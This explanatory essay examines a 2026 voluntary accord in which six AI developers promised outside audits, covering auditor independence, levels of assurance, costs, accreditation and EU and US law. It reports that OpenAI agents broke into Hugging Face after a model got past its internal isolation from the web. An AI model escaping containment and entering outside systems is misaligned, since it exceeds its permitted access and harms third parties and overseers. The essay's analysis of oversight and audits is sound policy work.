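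Under these dates, an auditor who starts on New Year's Day may have only a roadmap to examine until the company adopts its standards. The directors may meet as soon as it does, almost certainly before any audit is finished. Stan notes that the companies have no deadline for completing one.

The Jerusalem Post's story doesn't name any auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside evaluators, so either might present one of them as its auditor. The wording could cause problems, though, because the September text lets a company "partner with" an auditor or evaluator, while the December statement refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". METR refuses payment from AI companies, so no company can hire it in the ordinary sense. Monitoring a model is also a different job from assessing whether a company's controls work.

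### What the accord leaves out

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which pursues companies that deceive consumers. The accord depends on outsiders getting into the models, but Trump told reporters that this was very hard because the models were so complex.

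Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The phrase "operating as intended" gives them much of this freedom. If a company intended its software to check 1% of what its AI agents do for signs of hacking, an auditor could confirm that it checks 1% and give a favourable audit, even if 1% was far too little. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, the auditor would have verified the company's claim without evaluating its practice.

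The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and best practices. They know the technology better than anyone else, so it would be foolish to leave them out. But if they write the standards alone, auditors will be checking the companies against rules the companies chose.

According to the accord, these controls and audits will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But the companies haven't promised to publish any findings, give auditors access to particular records, or wait for an audit before releasing a model. A company can apparently change auditors the next year if it dislikes a report.

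The accord has defenders. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, regards it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves questions open. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start". Six rivals made the same promises on the same day, so none has to worry about being the only one paying for an audit. The deadlines are also easy to check, because anyone can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

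### Auditing a company instead of a model

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published eight months before the accord, is still the most detailed account of what a serious audit would involve. It recommends that auditors cover four kinds of risk: people deliberately misusing AI, AI systems behaving in unintended ways, theft of models or users' data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The accord's list of controls covers parts of the first two but doesn't mention theft or social harms, so an auditor could meet its terms without looking at either.

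They also argue that the auditor should examine the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest of the company. A company might show its auditor a well-guarded chatbot while its own engineers use a stronger model with wider permissions. An engineer might loosen a filter the day after the audit. Two systems that are safe separately might be dangerous when connected. The company might also protect its public product well but its research servers badly, and a thief who copied a model from them could run it without the safeguards the auditor had approved.

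An auditor therefore has to examine computing hardware and management as well as models. Records of computing use can show whether a company has trained a model it didn't disclose. Management matters partly because it affects how far the auditor can trust the other evidence. For example, a safety document is less reliable if its writer needed to reach a particular conclusion to keep a launch on schedule.

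### Four levels of assurance

Two audits with the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much checking lies behind a conclusion. The cost figures are their own loose estimates:

| Level | Duration | Access | What readers can rely on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | The auditor saw no glaring problem in that system, assuming the company told the truth | $300,000–$600,000 |
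| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems; sample logs; safety documents; incident records; interviews across the company | In the areas examined, the company does what its policies require | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any decision | The conclusion is very likely true, and most attempts at concealment would have failed | Several million dollars a year |
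| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that nobody can secretly alter; checks on hardware; unannounced inspections by several teams | The conclusion holds even if a well-funded company tried hard to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor can find mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss deliberate fraud. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it, so the work would not count as an audit under some other professions' standards. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the model under examination is the one customers use.

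At AAL-3, the auditor watches major training runs and releases as they happen, and someone other than the company pays for the audit. AAL-4 borrows from arms control verification, and its proponents think the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's promises about AI.

The paper recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable general-purpose AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It estimated that AAL-2 would become practical in the first half of 2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment, and even then both dates were uncertain.

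On these estimates, AAL-2 audits of all six signatories would cost more than $6 million in total. That is very little for companies of this size, so cost is a poor excuse for a weak audit. Finding enough people who can do the work will be harder than paying for it.

### What OpenAI's auditor would have needed

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a useful test of these levels. According to Deutscher, the model had got past an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

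Suppose OpenAI had already hired an auditor to examine its latest public model at AAL-1. The auditor would have needed a few weeks, permission to send the model many questions, versions of it without the safety filters, and a short description of the safeguards. OpenAI would also have had to agree not to look at the test questions or train on them, since a model can do well on questions it has already seen. The auditor might then have measured the model's hacking ability quite accurately.

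But the break-in came from a test inside the company, which an audit of a public product would not have covered. Even if the auditor had asked about internal tests, OpenAI would probably have said that it isolated them from the internet, and the auditor would have had to believe it.

An AAL-2 auditor would have had a better chance of finding the problem. With several months, records of earlier incidents and samples of test logs, the auditor could have compared OpenAI's rules for isolating models with what engineers did, and could also have interviewed security staff. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in. Those employees might have told an auditor what OpenAI's documents left out. But an auditor who sampled other tests and interviewed other people could still have missed the problem.

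The accord guarantees this auditor very little. It requires OpenAI to have an auditor, the auditor to assess the controls, and a committee of directors to receive the findings. It does cover internal tests, because the controls must operate during training and stop models from entering systems in unintended ways. But OpenAI could still limit the auditor to one product, three weeks and documents that management chooses.

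The lower level also fits the timetable better. An auditor hired on 31 December could finish a short AAL-1 review before the directors meet in late January, though the company might still be changing the controls under review. If an AAL-2 audit took three months, the report would arrive at the end of March at the earliest.

Some of the findings could soon be out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check different things at different intervals. They would examine slow-changing things such as safety culture once or twice a year, review major events such as a new release when they occur, and use software to monitor continuously for changes in how a model behaves. Auditors would list the conditions on which each finding depends, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. The accord doesn't commit the companies to a second audit or to a schedule of audits.

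### Who is qualified

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) calls the lack of rules on auditors a critical gap. Desai runs Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity and sells AI assurance. Desai points out that two developers could both keep the promise even if one's assessment was far less rigorous than the other's, and that customers might mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for approval of the whole system. A firm might also assess controls it had helped design.

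Desai also thinks that neither of the obvious candidates, AI testing specialists and professional auditors, can do the whole job. The specialists know how models behave and how people attack them, while the auditors know how to examine controls and evidence. An accountant can find out whether a manager signed the release approval but may not realise that the test behind it was too easy. A machine learning researcher might notice that immediately but never ask who had the power to waive the test.

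Some questions also need other experts, such as a biologist to judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a pathogen. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms pool their staff for an audit, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole of it.

Every team also needs a lawyer. If the audit covers regulatory compliance, someone has to know what the regulations require. Privacy law may limit access to training data, and export controls may bar foreign team members from seeing some technical information. The contract also determines how the auditor can settle a dispute over access and what the auditor may publish. METR's experience with redactions shows how much can depend on those terms.

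The accord doesn't require auditors to be accredited. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several grades of certificate, which auditors could lose for bad work. Certification is also beginning in the wider market. The startup AIUC has written a standard for AI safety audits with input from AI companies and more than 250 Fortune 500 executives, according to Deutscher. Desai reports that AIUC and the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, now offer certification under that standard together with SOC 2, an established examination of how companies protect data. The certification includes retesting AI agents every quarter. This should help businesses that buy AI agents, but it seems less suited to judging whether a developer can control its most powerful internal models. *Frontier AI Auditing* has two co-authors who work for AIUC, so the company has influenced the debate about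 auditing as well as the market for it.

Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, which also audits technology companies, wants rules for a different reason. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible audit market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Sullivan's worry is sound, even though both Sullivan's and Desai's firms would gain from rules that kept out less established competitors. If any audit satisfies the accord, a company has a reason to choose one that is quick, cheap and unlikely to find much, and a good auditor who quotes for six months' work will lose the contract. In New York, some employers used their own staff as "independent" auditors of hiring software, which suggests that this can happen even under a law that defines independence.

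Strict rules could also do harm at first, because few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for the companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit. Recent employees could still help with a narrow technical task if the audit disclosed their connections. That seems a sensible compromise, because an audit by people who have no ties to the industry but don't understand the models would be even less useful.

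### Who pays, and what changed after Enron

Before 2002, American accountants largely supervised themselves, and the consequences became clear when the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. Enron had hidden huge debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed Enron's risky accounting, noted that the fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep the client.

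An auditor's need to protect its reputation does not always keep it honest. Andersen had one of the best reputations in the industry and went out of business after losing it. The risk of ruin was real but distant and uncertain, while Enron paid Andersen fees every year.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The law banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. It made independent directors, rather than executives, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, and it required audit firms to change the partner in charge every five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards, inspects audits and can punish auditors.

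The AI companies could copy some of this without a law. They have already promised independent board committees, which could choose the auditor, agree the fee and approve any dismissal. That would be better than leaving these decisions to the executives whose work the auditor will examine. Each company could also promise to buy nothing else from its auditor. The terms should probably cover gifts as well as fees, since METR has received free tokens.

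However, directors would still be spending the company's money, an arrangement that Sarbanes-Oxley left in place for accountants. There is experimental evidence that this arrangement matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

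The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than the danger of an AI model. But the experiment is good evidence that auditors tell companies what they want to hear when the companies being audited choose and pay them, and that other arrangements are practical.

The six AI companies could pay into a common fund that assigned auditors to them. If a specialist firm audited all six for equal fees and had no other clients, each company would supply about 17% of the firm's income, above the usual limit of 10% or 15%. A fund would prevent any single company from withdrawing its share. The companies would have to accept that one auditor might see several competitors' secrets, a risk that accounting firms manage by keeping their teams separate.

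Brundage and colleagues also want an AI equivalent of the PCAOB, a nonprofit whose standards would need the government's final approval. The PCAOB's record shows why somebody should check the auditors. Its inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for at least part of the opinion. The inspectors choose some audits because they are riskier, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The public knows about these failures only because a separate body looks for them, and the accord provides for no such body.

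### Whether it is too early to audit

Ajeya Cotra's objection that AI safety has no settled standards to audit against applies to the accord too. An early audit might do harm if a company advertised a clean report and people relied on it more than the evidence justified.

The strength of this objection depends on what is being audited. An auditor can already find out whether a company tested a model before releasing it, whether managers followed the company's own rules, and whether a thief could easily copy the model. These questions concern records, procedures and computer security, and auditors have long experience with similar ones. But auditors have no reliable way to establish that a model isn't hiding dangerous aims, so an opinion on that would be an informed guess.

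When financial auditors can't get enough evidence, they may have to issue a "disclaimer", a statement that they are unable to give an opinion. An AI auditor could likewise confirm that a company had followed its testing procedure but decline to conclude that the model was safe. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access to evidence without a good reason, the auditor should hold the refusal against the company.

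Auditors can also make convenient judgements harder by writing down in advance what they will test and which results would count as a failure. Scientists do this so they can't change the question to suit the answer. It would show readers what the auditor considered dangerous before anybody knew how the model would do, though it wouldn't produce an agreed standard.

Waiting for perfect standards would also slow their development, because people learn what a standard should contain partly by trying to audit without one. The best course for 2027 is probably for the companies to commission AAL-2 audits of their procedures and security and publish what the auditors could not determine, but a brief certificate that a company's AI is safe would be worse than no audit.

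### Laws that could require more

The European Union has gone further than the accord in specifying who may evaluate a model. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies agree to have independent outsiders evaluate any model that poses "systemic risk", in addition to running their own tests. Evaluators must have expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and proper security for what they learn. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Because there are so few evaluators, companies could rely on the second exception.

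The code requires outsiders to evaluate models, not to audit whole companies, and signing it is voluntary. When it came out in 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. But the AI Act behind it binds all of them if they offer such models in Europe. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break the rules. Unlike the accord's auditors, these experts work for a regulator, and the company can't dismiss them.

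American state law relies more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to use any. An earlier California bill would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

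Disclosure laws can still make a voluntary promise risky to break. California forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their own published safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company writes its accord commitments into its framework and ignores them, the state's attorney general could sue. More generally, a company that advertises an independent audit it never had may be deceiving consumers or investors.

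WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to keep them consistent with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. "Morally binding" may therefore understate the accord's legal effect. That possibility also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since a promise of controls that operate "as intended" is hard for a prosecutor to use against them.

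Private lawsuits add similar pressure. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the dangers. Liability would give companies a reason to look for faults before somebody gets hurt. It could also make them fear written audits that a plaintiff might use against them, or lead them to hire auditors through a law firm and claim privilege over the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established practice, provided it doesn't let companies escape liability for the harm they cause.

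Congress is considering three proposals that would go much further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would do this without setting binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
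- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would have a role similar to METR's at Anthropic, but with government authority, like bank supervisors. However, the government would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three is likely to become law soon. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Trump still opposes federal AI legislation and can veto it. But Congress can investigate without his signature, and WilmerHale tells AI companies to expect inquiries early in the new year. By then each of the six should have hired an auditor, and a committee could ask what that auditor has been allowed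 to see.
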